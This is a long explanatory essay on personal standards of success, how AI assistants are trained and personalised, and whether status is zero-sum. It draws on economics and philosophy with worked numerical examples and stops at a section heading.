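# Letting people choose their own standards of success, and whether AI that serves those standards raises overall welfare

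## What does it mean to choose your own standard of success?

A person's standard of success is what they count as doing well, including how much weight they give each part of life. Two people in the same position can have different standards. Suppose Ruth and Karl are accountants, and each has been offered both a senior post with high pay and long hours and a four-day week on a lower salary. Ruth wants income because she pays for her parents' care, while Karl wants time with his children. Both ask an AI assistant which job to take. If the assistant assumes that good career advice raises earnings, it will recommend the senior post to both of them, which is bad advice for Karl, and if it assumes that good advice protects free time, it will give Ruth bad advice by recommending the four-day week.

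We can score the senior post 9 out of 10 for income and 2 for free time, and the four-day week 5 and 8. Ruth puts 80% of her weight on income and 20% on free time, and Karl does the reverse. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results makes the senior post worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 to Ruth but only 3.4 to Karl. Economists call such a number a utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for a person. Here it measures how well someone does by their own standard rather than a shared or outside one.

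| Advice | Ruth's utility | Karl's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior post for both | 7.6 | 3.4 | 11.0 |
| Four-day week for both | 5.6 | 7.4 | 13.0 |
| Senior post for Ruth, four-day week for Karl | 7.6 | 7.4 | 15.0 |

The last column is one measure of aggregate welfare, or how well off everyone is as a group, which is usually the sum or average of individual utilities. An assistant that used the average of the two standards, half income and half free time, would recommend the four-day week to both people. This is better than recommending the other job to both, but it still gives Ruth the job that is worse by her own standard.

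Moving from "senior post for both" to separate advice is a Pareto improvement, meaning that someone gains and nobody loses. Moving from "senior post for both" to "four-day week for both" raises the sum from 11 to 13 but leaves Ruth worse off. We can identify a Pareto improvement just by knowing which outcome each person prefers. To add utilities, we have to know that a point of Ruth's is worth the same as a point of Karl's, and we can't learn that from their preferences. Tripling all of Ruth's scores leaves her preferences unchanged, but "senior post for both" then beats "four-day week for both" by 26.2 to 24.2. So a claim that most people are better off by their own standards is easier to check than a claim that the total has gone up.

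Real people also differ in their aims, as the fictional Ruth and Karl do. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews that an AI conducted in December 2025 with users of Claude, the company's assistant, in 159 countries. According to Kargi Chauhan's summary on a personal blog, the main hope was professional excellence for 18.8% of respondents, time freedom for 11.1% and financial independence for 9.7%, and no category reached a fifth. Claude put each reply into a single category, so the figures don't show how any one person weighs money against time.

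### Where an assistant's default standard comes from

Before its developers turn it into an assistant, a language model only continues text. It learns a standard for good answers mainly from people's comparisons. A person reads a request and two or more candidate replies, then marks which is better. Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons.

The developers then train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a reply and returns a score. They fit it so that gaps in score match the human judgements, usually with this formula, in which r is the score:

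P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores stand for a coin toss. A lead of one point means that people should pick A about 73% of the time.

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant writes replies to many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because an assistant trained on the score alone can start producing strange text that happens to score well. They then maximise the average of r(reply) − β × (distance from the starting model), where r is the reward model's score and a small β lets the assistant move further from the starting model. This training produces the assistant's default behaviour, which is what it does when nobody has told it otherwise.

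Suppose someone asks for career advice without stating their priorities, and 60% of the judges prefer the reply that favours pay while 40% prefer the one that favours free time. An ordinary reward model has no input for who the judge was, so it fits a single gap between the replies, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the starting model gave the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, the assistant that maximises the formula gives the pro-pay reply about 98% of the time. A modest majority among the judges therefore produces nearly the same default for everybody. Theorists have studied how much average welfare such training can lose.

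Training no longer relies only on comparisons. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that personality, safety limits and instruction-following often call for different training techniques. Its target for all of them is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) checked that target against outside opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests. They ranked four replies to each request, explained their choices and wrote rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading an answer. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

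There are reasons to be cautious about that 80%. OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec, and every participant had to read English. The exercise also looked for preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that for some disagreements no single default will satisfy everyone, and it raises the possibility of offering several defaults built on different values. Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for the wider aim of designing AI to serve people with differing values instead of one average person.

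### How a user changes the default

Karl does not have to wait for that research. The simplest remedy is to tell the assistant what he wants. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users can write custom instructions about what ChatGPT should know about them and how it should respond, and that these apply to new conversations until the user changes them. Claude users can likewise write instructions for the whole account, add others for a single project, and choose a "style" that sets tone and format, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*.

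An AI with memory can pick up part of a user's standard without the user deliberately choosing it. Claude has had memory on free and paid plans since March 2026, according to Shannon Glennon's Syracuse University guide, *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*. After each chat, the software adds details such as the user's role and preferences to a running summary, which the user can read and edit. A standard that Karl never wrote down can therefore shape the answers he gets, and it will be accurate only if his past chats were a fair sample of what he cares about.

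ChatGPT also offers ready-made personalities, such as Professional, Candid, Quirky and Cynical. OpenAI states that a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows, and that someone who picks Friendly and asks for computer code will get ordinary code. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes separate menus for adjusting warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and the number of emoji.

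A rubric is the most exact of these tools. Karl could list free evenings, commuting time and pay, assign points to each, and ask the assistant to grade both offers. To do this, he would have to know how much each one matters to him. Researchers have begun to test whether the criteria people write for an AI match what they care about.

Instructions, memories and rubrics reach the model as extra text alongside the request, without anyone retraining it for Karl. The assistant follows them because earlier training rewarded it for following what users write, so Karl's standard applies only within the developer's. The more thorough alternative is a personalised reward model, whose scores depend on which user the assistant is serving.

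### What the developers permit

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed to letting users and developers "fully customize model behavior" within boundaries that the company sets. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out those boundaries as an order of authority. Root rules come first and cover such things as help with weapons. Nobody can override them. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change them. They are followed by the instructions of developers who build products on the model, and then by those of users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

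OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* list an update in December 2025, mainly about users under 18, and another on August 18, 2026, which adds to the guidance on teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and being clear about what the assistant can do. Neither entry mentions a change to the order of authority, and OpenAI's March 2026 account describes the same structure.

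How easily a user can shift a default depends on what it protects. Tone and style can adapt to hints. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but OpenAI wants them to change only on an explicit instruction, so that a change in factual stance stays visible to the person who asked for it. OpenAI also promises that personalisation in ChatGPT will never override anything above the level of a guideline, and objectivity is one level above. These rules seem to conflict when a user sets a standing custom instruction to argue from one political side, which is both personalisation and an explicit instruction. The promise probably applies only to OpenAI's own tailoring, not to what users explicitly request, but the text is ambiguous.

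Developers' instructions also take priority over users'. If a school's tutoring app allows only hints, a pupil who demands the full solution should still get a hint. OpenAI defends this by trusting that developers who restrict users too heavily will lose out in an open market. That argument is fair for someone choosing among recipe apps, but weak for a pupil because the school chose the app. ConductAtlas' *Operator and User Softcoded Permission Hierarchy*, a third-party summary of the document that accompanied the model Claude Sonnet 5, describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic. Anthropic sets the limits, the businesses that deploy Claude expand or restrict its defaults within them, and users adjust whatever those businesses leave open.

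Both companies thus grant choice within limits. OpenAI keeps those limits in writing, rather than leaving them to the judgement of ever more capable models, because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". It is also wary of training models to obey or refuse according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, since that would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It adds that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

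### Standards for answers, standards for a life

Nearly all of these settings express a user's view of what makes a reply good, rather than what makes their life go well. Karl could ask for short, blunt replies without emoji, get them, and rate the conversation highly, but still end up in a job that keeps him from his children. Most studies of AI and preferences measure satisfaction with answers, because a judge can rate a reply in a minute, while a career takes decades. Evidence that people like personalised answers is therefore only indirect evidence that personalisation improves their lives.

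A user who tells an assistant "I would give up a fifth of my pay for a free day each week" has stated part of a standard for their life, and the assistant can use it to shape an answer. When the user has stated nothing, the assistant falls back on the developer's defaults. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person, and that their long-term aims include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. If a conversation seems to run against those aims, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. It should also leave large choices to the user. OpenAI's example reply to "Should I break up with him?" begins by telling the user that only they can decide.

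One limit on people's choice of standards affects how they live as well as the answers they receive. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level rule that discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Users cannot turn this rule off, even if they sincerely consider an exclusive bond with an AI part of a good life.

### Three claims

The hope that most people will be better off if they choose their own standards of success and AI serves those standards depends on three claims. Any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

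More people can succeed when standards differ. If everyone measures success by salary rank, only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth, however rich they all become. If some count salary and others count free evenings, more of them can do well at once. How many more depends partly on whether people also want status in the eyes of others, and on whether status is zero-sum, meaning that one person's gain is always matched by others' losses.

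Whether succeeding by one's own standard makes a person better off is a separate question. Karl may take the four-day week, meet his standard in full and find that he misses the work. He might also stay in a bad job and lower his expectations, which would raise his score without changing his life. Anyone who treats a person's own judgment as final has to account for both outcomes.

The last claim is that an AI that serves each person's own standard raises total welfare, compared with one that serves everyone by the same standard. In the table, the total is two points higher than under the best uniform advice. But the table contains only two people, who live in different cities and don't compete, and the assistant knows their weights exactly. If Ruth and Karl worked at the same firm and both wanted its only senior post, the gains from advising each of them could not simply be added together,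 because the better the assistant served Ruth, the worse Karl's chances would become.

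## Is status zero-sum?

"Status" can mean a rank, such as third in the class, or an amount of esteem, such as the respect a surgeon gets from her coworkers. If status is zero-sum, an assistant that helped Ruth become the most admired accountant at her firm would take admiration away from her colleagues. Otherwise, more people can have status at once, and letting them choose different standards of success may be one way to bring that about.

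### One ranking

If ten people are ranked from 1 to 10, their ranks add up to 55 whatever the order, and for n people the total is n(n + 1)/2. When the person in seventh place climbs to third, the people in places three to six each drop by one, so the four places gained match the four places lost. Ties don't change the total, because two people who share third and fourth place count as 3.5 each. Adding people doesn't raise the average standing either, because in a ranking of any size the average person outranks half of the others.

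If all ten care only about their rank, no change in the ranking can help one of them without hurting another, so no Pareto improvement is possible. Separate career advice, by contrast, could help both Ruth and Karl.

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional good", doubted that economic growth could make everyone middle-class, as politicians had long promised. A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on having more or better than others. Hirsch's own category also included things that crowding spoils, such as a house in countryside that is quiet only until everyone moves there. An economy can keep producing more food and cars per person, but it can't produce more places at the top. The first graduate in a family has more education than her grandfather had, yet she may have a worse choice of jobs if most other applicants now have degrees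 too.

### Arms races

In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, the economist Robert Frank (2005) asks readers to choose between two worlds. In the first, they live in a 4,000-square-foot house while everyone else has 6,000 square feet. In the second, they have 3,000 while everyone else has 2,000. Most people choose the second, where their house is smaller but bigger than the neighbours'. Frank then offers a choice between four weeks of vacation where others get six and two weeks where others get one. Most people take the four weeks, even though everyone else gets more. Housing is therefore more positional than vacation time, meaning that people care more about how theirs compares with what others have.

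In a simple game, Ada and Ben each have a life worth 10 points. Either can work extra evenings to buy a bigger house, but loses 3 points from having less free time. Whoever has the bigger house gains 5 points from status, and the other person loses 5. If the houses are the same size, neither person's status changes. Each cell of the table gives Ada's points, then Ben's.

| | Ben holds back | Ben works extra |
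|---|---|---|
| Ada holds back | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| Ada works extra | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

Ada is better off working extra whatever Ben does. She gets 12 points instead of 10 if he holds back, and 7 instead of 5 if he works extra too. Ben reasons the same way, so both work extra, their houses end up level, and each gets 7 points instead of the 10 they would have had if both had held back. Status is zero-sum in this game because the points for standing cancel out in every cell, but competing for it lowers the total from 20 to 14.

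Frank compares this to two countries that cut domestic spending to arm against each other and end up no safer. His argument requires that people care more about relative position for some goods than for others. If Ada minded having less free time than Ben as much as she minded having the smaller house, she would lose as much standing by working extra evenings as she gained from the house, and would have no reason to start working them.

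Surveys mostly support that difference. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes several of them. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson reported in 2007 that a random sample of Swedes treated income and cars as highly positional, but not leisure or car safety. In 2005, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found that houses and cars were more positional than vacation and insurance, but that people still cared considerably about their relative position in the latter two. That makes the gap smaller than Frank's two examples suggest, which should weaken the race.

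*How not to buy happiness* (Frank, 2004) describes an old puzzle in which the rich are clearly happier than the poor within any country at any one time, yet average happiness barely moves when everyone's income rises together. Richard Easterlin and others concluded that happiness depends on relative income. National averages are a weak test of that, because much else changes while a country grows richer. Comparing neighbours is a better test. Erzo Luttmer found that people with richer neighbours report being less happy, and differences in who chooses to live in such neighbourhoods did not seem to explain the link. Neumark and Postlewaite found that women were 16 to 25% more likely to look for paid work if their sister's husband out-earned their own. Neither result isolates the effect of rank, since the size of the income gap may also matter.

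Frank's most visible example is American housing. Between 1980 and 2001, the median new house grew from under 1,600 square feet to over 2,100, more than twice the increase that standard theories of spending predict from the median earner's income. He explains this as a cascade in which the richest build bigger houses, changing what the people just below them consider acceptable, and so on down the income scale. Easier mortgages and other factors could have contributed, but US counties with more unequal earnings also have higher house prices, more bankruptcies and longer commutes, as the cascade explanation would predict.

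Frank thinks the race would continue even if people stopped envying their neighbours, because many real rewards depend on relative spending. Good American schools are in expensive districts, so a family that spends less on housing than others do sends its children to a worse school, however little the parents care about appearances. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that positional spending often does large, tangible harm to people who can't easily avoid it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to escape competition by choosing a different standard. Even if Ben decides that house size means nothing to him, Ada's house may still get her children into the better school.

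Frank's remedy is to tax the spending, much as governments charge factories for pollution. In the game, a truce benefits both players, but it may not benefit everyone when people care about how far ahead they are as well as their rank. In *Cardinal Sins?*, a model by the economist Ed Hopkins, people also overspend on status, yet the arrangement with the highest total welfare can leave the rich worse off than they were when competing.

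### AI that helps everyone compete

Suppose now that Ada and Ben are applying for the same job, and the 3 points represent the evenings each would spend on an application. An AI assistant reduces the 3 points to 1. If both use it and send one application each, they both end up with 9 points, which is better than the 7 they would have without it but worse than the 10 they would have if neither had to spend time applying.

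Even that gain depends on Ada and Ben each stopping at one application. If they can always do a little more, they are in an all-pay auction, a contest in which everybody pays their bid and only the highest bidder wins. Two equal rivals together spend, on average, the whole difference between winning and losing. Here that is 10 points, or 5 each, which leaves each of them with 5. This holds however little effort a single application takes. When applications get easier, Ada and Ben send more of them, or polish each one for longer, until they have spent as much as before. An employer who accepted only one application from each person would help them more than a better assistant would.

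Both would still have good reason to use the AI. If Ben uses it and Ada doesn't, each application takes her three times as much effort as it takes him. If she uses it too, she will probably call it very helpful, and given that Ben has it, she will be right. But we can't tell from her satisfaction whether the two of them together are better off than before the assistant existed.

Some competitive help raises total welfare. A tutor that improves every pupil's algebra leaves the class ranking unchanged, but the pupils now know more algebra. They gain little if a coach teaches them all to guess what the examiner wants. Most real help does some of both. The more an assistant pushes everyone toward one standard, such as salary or exam rank, the more of its effort goes into helping people overtake each other.

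### Separate ladders

The economist David Friedman, in *The Economics of Status*, accepts that one person's status is relative to another's but denies that this makes status zero-sum. He remembers Harvard as a place with "everyone at the top of his own ladder". Students who loved drama thought they were the most important people on campus and that everyone else was there to be the audience. Students who loved politics thought the same of themselves and saw their friends as voters. Because the two groups valued different things, a drama student and a politics student could each rank themselves above the other. The philosopher Robert Nozick had made the related point that many people can more easily have self-esteem when they give weight to different talents.

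Friedman's other main example is hobbies. He writes that nursing was not a high-status job for a man, but that this may not matter much to a nurse who is also King of the Middle Kingdom, a title in a medieval re-enactment society. The king's subjects look up to him, and no doctor loses anything as a result. In the game, this is like Ben no longer caring about houses. Ada works her extra evenings and gets 12, Ben keeps his 10, and the total of 22 is higher than any in the table.

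Friedman concludes that the last thing a society should want is an objective ranking that everyone accepts, and that if it gets one, people will set up subgroups with their own rankings. He admits that he exaggerates about Harvard and that some students there surely thought they were at the bottom.

Not all his examples support him. He suggests that teachers accept modest pay partly because they are in charge of their classrooms. But a teacher is in charge because twenty-odd children have to obey her, so this looks like a single hierarchy with the children below her. He also cares about his status as he perceives it, whereas status normally depends on what other people think. The drama student can think highly of himself without the politics student agreeing.

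The blogger Jeff Kaufman argues in *Parallel Status Hierarchies* (jefftk, 2018) that a status ranking needs only local agreement to work. A hundred villagers can't all be the top villager, but they can all agree that even the lowest of them ranks above any outsider, and every other village can believe the same about itself. Birdwatchers and folk dancers do this too, so everyone can be near the top of the ranking used by the people they spend time with. Kaufman compares this to most drivers rating themselves above average because some care about speed and others about safety.

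Kaufman's scheme improves people's average rank within their own village but not their average rank overall. Suppose a hundred people live in ten villages of ten. In a single ranking, the average place is 50.5. In Kaufman's scheme, villagers put their own ten in the top ten places, so the average place within the village is 5.5 and even the least respected villager is tenth. But they also put the ninety outsiders in places 11 to 100, so the average person is in place 55.5 according to people in other villages. If all hundred people's opinions count equally, the average place is still 50.5.

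So everyone can rise in status only if outsiders' opinions count for less, as they often do. A birdwatcher rarely needs the admiration of people who don't watch birds. Frank himself argues that people care most about their rank among those nearby and hardly at all about people far away, which supports Kaufman's argument. The argument is weaker when the outsider is a landlord or an employer.

Kaufman adds two qualifications. People deep in a subculture still think of a senator or a film star as high status, so he treats status within the subculture as a bonus on top of a global ranking. He also says the bonuses don't "just stack", because his standing as a dancer, a Google employee and a member of an online community counts together only among people who belong to all three groups.

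Neither point makes status zero-sum again. Suppose someone's place in the global ranking is worth 4 points, her dance group adds 3 when she is dancing, and her team adds 2 when she is at work. These add up to 9, but if she spends a tenth of her waking time dancing and two fifths at work, her average is 4 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 5.1. That is still more than 4, and everyone else can have such a bonus too. But a third group would take up time that she now spends with the first two. Friedman seems to expect a larger bonus, because his nurse presumably remembers being a king while he empties bedpans. Both writers rely on personal experience, and how far people carry their standing from one setting to another is an open question.

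The global ranking may also be weaker than Kaufman supposes. *Status Inequality and Status Hierarchies* (Accominotti, 2024) reviews studies in which Americans sorted occupations by social standing. Respondents differed widely, and those in lower-ranked occupations differed most. People who had been to college tended to put all jobs requiring a degree in one group, clearly above the rest. People without a degree drew more gradual and less predictable distinctions. The agreed ranking is thus clearest to those who do well in it, and people lower down may already have some freedom to judge status differently. These studies are about jobs, though, and people who disagree about electricians and bookkeepers may still all look up to a film star.

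### Ranks and amounts of esteem

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "status differences", which the sociologist Accominotti calls status inequality and status hierarchy. Researchers who study status inequality add up the esteem each person receives from everyone else. One study of California wine did this by counting wineries' purchases of grapes from other regions, treating each purchase as a sign of respect. Researchers who study status hierarchies look at how one person distributes esteem among others, such as how a survey respondent ranks twenty occupations.

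If I move plumbers up in my own ranking, I have to move something else down. But as Friedman points out, my neighbour doesn't have to use the same ranking. The total esteem people receive can also grow, because I can come to respect all my colleagues more without respecting anyone less. People who say status must be zero-sum are usually thinking of one shared ranking, while those who deny it are thinking of either many rankings or total esteem.

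*A rising tide lifts all boats* (Flynn and Xu, 2023) tested whether total esteem within a group is fixed. Forty teams of four students each had 18 minutes to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and tape, with a marshmallow on top. After hearing the results, the students rated each teammate from 1 to 5 on respect, the value of their contributions and their influence. The average rating was higher in teams that thought they had done well, with a correlation of 0.53. If total esteem were fixed, the average would not depend on how the team did. The correlation with the tower's actual height was weaker, at 0.28, and could have been due to chance.

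In a second study, 358 full-time employees recalled a recent team project, either a success or a failure, and rated three teammates. The average rating was 3.79 for successful teams and 3.38 for unsuccessful ones, a fairly large difference of 0.61 standard deviations. The difference shrank but remained after controlling for how much people liked their teammates. Successful colleagues did not seem clearly better-looking, so people probably weren't just rating them higher on everything. Only 15 of the 358 people mentioned other teams when they described their project, which is some evidence that winning teams don't gain only what losing teams lose.

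The employees were relying on memory, and people may think well of colleagues for many reasons after a project succeeds. The ratings also did not measure whether anybody minded being the least respected member of a respected team. Still, they are direct evidence against the idea that the total amount of respect is fixed. Someone always ranks fourth in a four-person team, but that person can be more respected than the leader of another team.

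More esteem overall doesn't mean that most people get a good share of it. Accominotti reports that in many fields a tiny number of people receive most of the recognition, far more than their talent would explain. The best-supported reason is that people take existing esteem as a sign of ability, so a small early lead grows. The few stars raise the average, and most people are below it. Roger Gould's model of small groups includes a tendency that counteracts this concentration. People dislike giving esteem and getting none back, so they direct some of it to less popular members who are likely to return it. That may be one reason ordinary members fare better in a small club than in a national field.

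### What a place is worth

Even when ranks add up to a fixed total, the welfare people get from them may not. One reason, as in the house game, is that people give things up to compete. Another is that some people care more about rank than others. If first place is worth 10 points to Ada and 2 to Ben, and second place is worth nothing to either, total welfare is 10 when Ada is first and 2 when Ben is, even though one person is first and the other second in both cases.

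Frank argues that employees value rank differently and trade it for pay without noticing. Firms tend to pay their best workers less than those workers add to output, and their weakest workers more. Suppose the best worker in an office produces $100,000 a year and earns $90,000, while the weakest produces $60,000 and earns $70,000. If being the star is worth $15,000 to the best worker, she gains more in status than the $10,000 she gives up in pay. The weakest worker gets an extra $10,000 for coming last, which he would have accepted for $5,000. Each is $5,000 better off than if they were paid exactly what they produced and had no colleagues to compare themselves with. Those who dislike being outranked can look for an office where they would rank higher. Firms may also narrow pay gaps for other reasons, such as managers wanting to avoid quarrels, so the pattern fits Frank's theory without proving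 it.

In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) measured how much standing was worth to people in money. In their experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour, other people could learn how each participant had done. This public recognition led participants to do more in every experiment. High performers gained significantly from it, and low performers lost significantly. Fries (2023) reran the analysis of the charity experiment, which used online, laboratory and classroom samples, on the original data and reproduced the results.

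Whether one person's gain in status cancels another's loss depends on how pride and shame grow with distance from the average. For example, a gym might post the attendance of three members who go 2, 5 and 8 times a month, for an average of 5. If each visit above the average brings pride worth $1 and each visit short of it brings shame equivalent to losing $1, the most frequent visitor gains $3 and the least frequent loses $3, so the total is zero. If a missing visit hurts twice as much as an extra one pleases, the loss is $6 and the group is $3 worse off, although the members rank in the same order. We would have to weigh the benefits of the extra exercise against that loss.

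### Believing that status is zero-sum

People act on their beliefs about status, whether or not those beliefs are true. *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023) defines a zero-sum belief as the belief that one side's gains must come at another's expense, regardless of how resources are really distributed. In one experiment it reviews, students who saw that many high grades had already been given expected the next grades to be lower. Davidai and Tepper trace such beliefs to threat, real or imagined scarcity, and not stopping to think.

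Andrews-Fearon and Davidai (2022) studied beliefs about status. Davidai and Tepper report that seeing status as zero-sum makes people more willing to use dominance, such as pressure and intimidation, to rise in rank. The belief can therefore be partly self-fulfilling, because people who get ahead by intimidating colleagues gain at their expense, which may not be true of people who get ahead by helping them.

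The way people learn about their performance seems to affect whether they see success as zero-sum. Chun, Sherf and Slepian (2023) found that feedback comparing someone with others strengthened zero-sum beliefs even when the comparison was favourable. Davidai (2023) found, in ten studies with 3,628 participants, that people who perceived more inequality were more likely to see success as zero-sum. Accominotti describes experiments he ran with Daniel Tadmon in which numerical ratings made observers more willing to reward unequal performances unequally. An AI coach that told Karl he was in the 40th percentile of accountants for income could have a similar effect, although these researchers did not test AI. The coach could instead tell him how many evenings he had spent with his children this month compared with last.

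*Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) reports 12 studies in which 2,615 participants consistently overestimated how zero-sum other people's beliefs were. This mistake wouldn't change the outcome of the house game, because Ada does best by working extra whatever she expects Ben to do. But suppose that having the bigger house is worth only 2 points, while having the smaller one still costs 5. If Ben holds back, Ada gets 10 by holding back too and 9 by working extra, so she prefers to hold back. If Ben works extra, she gets 7 by doing the same and 5 by holding back. Both would now be content with small houses, but if each expects the other to work extra, both will do so and end up with 7 points instead of 10.

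## How can most people do well by their own standards?

Robert Nozick gave one answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argues that people judge how good they are at something by comparing themselves with others. In one of his examples, a man in an isolated mountain village can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150. His neighbours can sink only one, so everyone there thinks he is very good. Then Jerry West, a star professional, arrives. The man shoots as well as he did the day before, but his comparison group, the people he measures himself against, has changed.

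People compare themselves along many dimensions, such as wealth, looks, intelligence and sympathy for others, and may weight them differently. If everybody uses the same weights, those who score badly on the most important dimension are likely to feel inferior. Nozick points out that everyone might see themselves as near the top if their weights differ. He concludes that a society can best avoid wide gaps in self-esteem by having no common weighting. He doubts that any central campaign could bring this about, since people would rank each other by how much they had contributed to the campaign.

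Nozick also warns egalitarians that if a society made all incomes equal, people would compare themselves on whatever differences remained, and with fewer dimensions to choose from, more of them would find that they did badly on every one. Anthony de Jasay replies in *Envy*, on Econlib, that people never run out of dimensions. He writes that even Mao's young cultural revolutionaries barely reduced the range of inequalities in China. Someone who habitually compares himself with others will notice a new inequality as soon as an old one disappears. After the châteaux burned in the French Revolution, the peasant who had envied the lord could envy the lawyer who bought up church property with nearly worthless paper money.

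De Jasay disputes the idea that levelling incomes would relieve envy, and he doesn't object to varied standards. But his argument is also a problem for Nozick's hope, because a society with endless dimensions of comparison gives everyone something to be bad at as well as something to be good at.

### Counting skills

Suppose skills are independent, so that how well someone sings doesn't predict how well she cooks. Half of all people are below the median on any one skill, a quarter are below it on both of two skills, and 1/2^K are below it on all of K skills. The remaining 1 − 1/2^K are above the median on at least one.

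| Number of independent skills | Above the median on at least one | Above the median on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.8% |

Nozick observes that some people are content if they do well on one reasonably important dimension, while others think badly of themselves if they do badly on any. Having more skills to be judged on helps the first group and hurts the second. De Jasay's envious man is like the second group, because he keeps looking until he finds a comparison that he loses.

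Being above the median is also an easy standard to meet. If skills are independent, the share of people in the top tenth on at least one of K skills is 1 − 0.9^K, which exceeds one half only when K is at least seven.

Real skills are rarely independent. Good health, money and schooling help with many things, so people who do well on one dimension tend to do well on others. If two skills follow normal distributions with correlation r, the share of people below the median on both is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). At a correlation of 0.5, that share is one third, so two thirds of people are above the median on at least one skill, compared with three quarters if the skills were independent. As the correlation approaches 1, the two skills rank people the same way, and the share above the median on at least one falls to half. Skills that compete for the same hours can be negatively correlated, and at a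 correlation of −0.5 the share rises to five sixths.

None of this helps people who don't care about what they are good at. Ruth, the accountant who cares mainly about income, may be the best swimmer in her street and still think she is doing badly. To do well by her own standard, she has to earn more or come to value swimming.

### Getting better at what you value

Luís Santos-Pinto and Joel Sobel (2005), in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*, show that most people can rate themselves above average without anyone being vain or mistaken. In their model, ability depends on several skills, and each person weighs those skills differently. Everyone starts with an endowment, such as time, money or talent, and uses it to build the skills that most raise their ability by their own weights. Each person then ranks the population by the same weights. A person's self-image is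 the share of the population that they rank no higher than themselves.

Take two drivers. Petra lives in a city and thinks that parking matters most. Nils lives where the roads freeze and thinks that handling a car on ice matters most. If x is the time someone has spent practising parking and y the time spent practising on ice, their ability is

a√x + b√y

where a and b are the weights of whoever is judging. The square roots mean that each extra day of practice adds less than the one before. Petra's weights are 2 for parking and 1 for ice, and Nils has them the other way round. Each has five days to practise. With this formula, the best plan is to divide the time in proportion to the squares of the weights, which is 4 to 1.

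| | Days on parking | Days on ice | Ability by Petra's weights | Ability by Nils's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Nils | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Someone who divides the time evenly | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Petra gives herself 5 and Nils 4, while Nils gives himself 5 and Petra 4. Ability grows with the square root of practice time, so Nils would need (5/4)² = 1.5625 times as much practice, or about 7.8 days instead of 5, for Petra to consider him her equal. Nils likewise thinks Petra would need 56% more time to match him.

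In a larger population, half the drivers might share Petra's weights and half Nils's, with practice time in each half spread evenly from 0 to 10 days. Petra, who has practised for 5 days, ranks herself above half of the drivers who share her weights and above the 78% of drivers in Nils's half who have practised for less than 7.8 days. She therefore ranks herself above 64% of all drivers, although her practice time is the median. The 61% of drivers with more than about 3.9 days of practice all rank themselves in the top half, and a fifth of drivers rank themselves in the top tenth.

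Petra could have divided her time as Nils did, but by her weights her own plan was better. She must therefore rate herself at least as highly as anyone who had the same endowment or less, whatever they did with it. The same reasoning applies to everyone, so nobody's self-image is lower than their place in the ranking of endowments, and most people's is higher. Santos-Pinto and Sobel prove that at least a tenth of people will claim to be in the top tenth, at least a quarter in the top quarter, at least half in the top half, and so on for every fraction.

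The effect is strongest when people start out equal. If all drivers had five days of practice, each would rate themselves at least as good as anyone else. Large differences in what people start with weaken the effect, because a 56% advantage isn't enough to put someone with one day of practice ahead of someone with nine.

### Who is in the comparison group?

Petra's good opinion of herself comes entirely from comparing herself with drivers who use different weights. Drivers who share her weights all rank one another the same way, so exactly half of them are in the top half. If Petra joined a club for city drivers and compared herself only with its members, her self-image would fall from 64% to 50%.

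Petra's case is almost the opposite of Kaufman's subcultures, since his folk dancers gain by ignoring outsiders and she gains by noticing that outsiders park badly. To get both benefits at once, people have to compare themselves favorably with outsiders without caring what those outsiders think of them. That is psychologically possible, and perhaps common.

In the model, people's self-esteem rises, but their average status in the eyes of others stays the same. Drivers in the example rank themselves above 59% of the population on average, but if everyone's opinion counts equally, their average rank is still in the middle, as it was in Kaufman's villages.

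Choosing how to divide their practice time benefits drivers even if they never compare themselves with others. If a driving school made all its pupils split their time evenly between parking and ice, Petra and Nils would each reach only 4.7 by their own weights, compared with 5 when they choose for themselves. The school would have to give them 11% more practice time to make up the difference. Petra keeps this benefit even in her club of city drivers. It is smaller than the 56% lead she thinks she has over Nils, but it is a better guide to how much her life has improved.

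### Easy skills and vague ones

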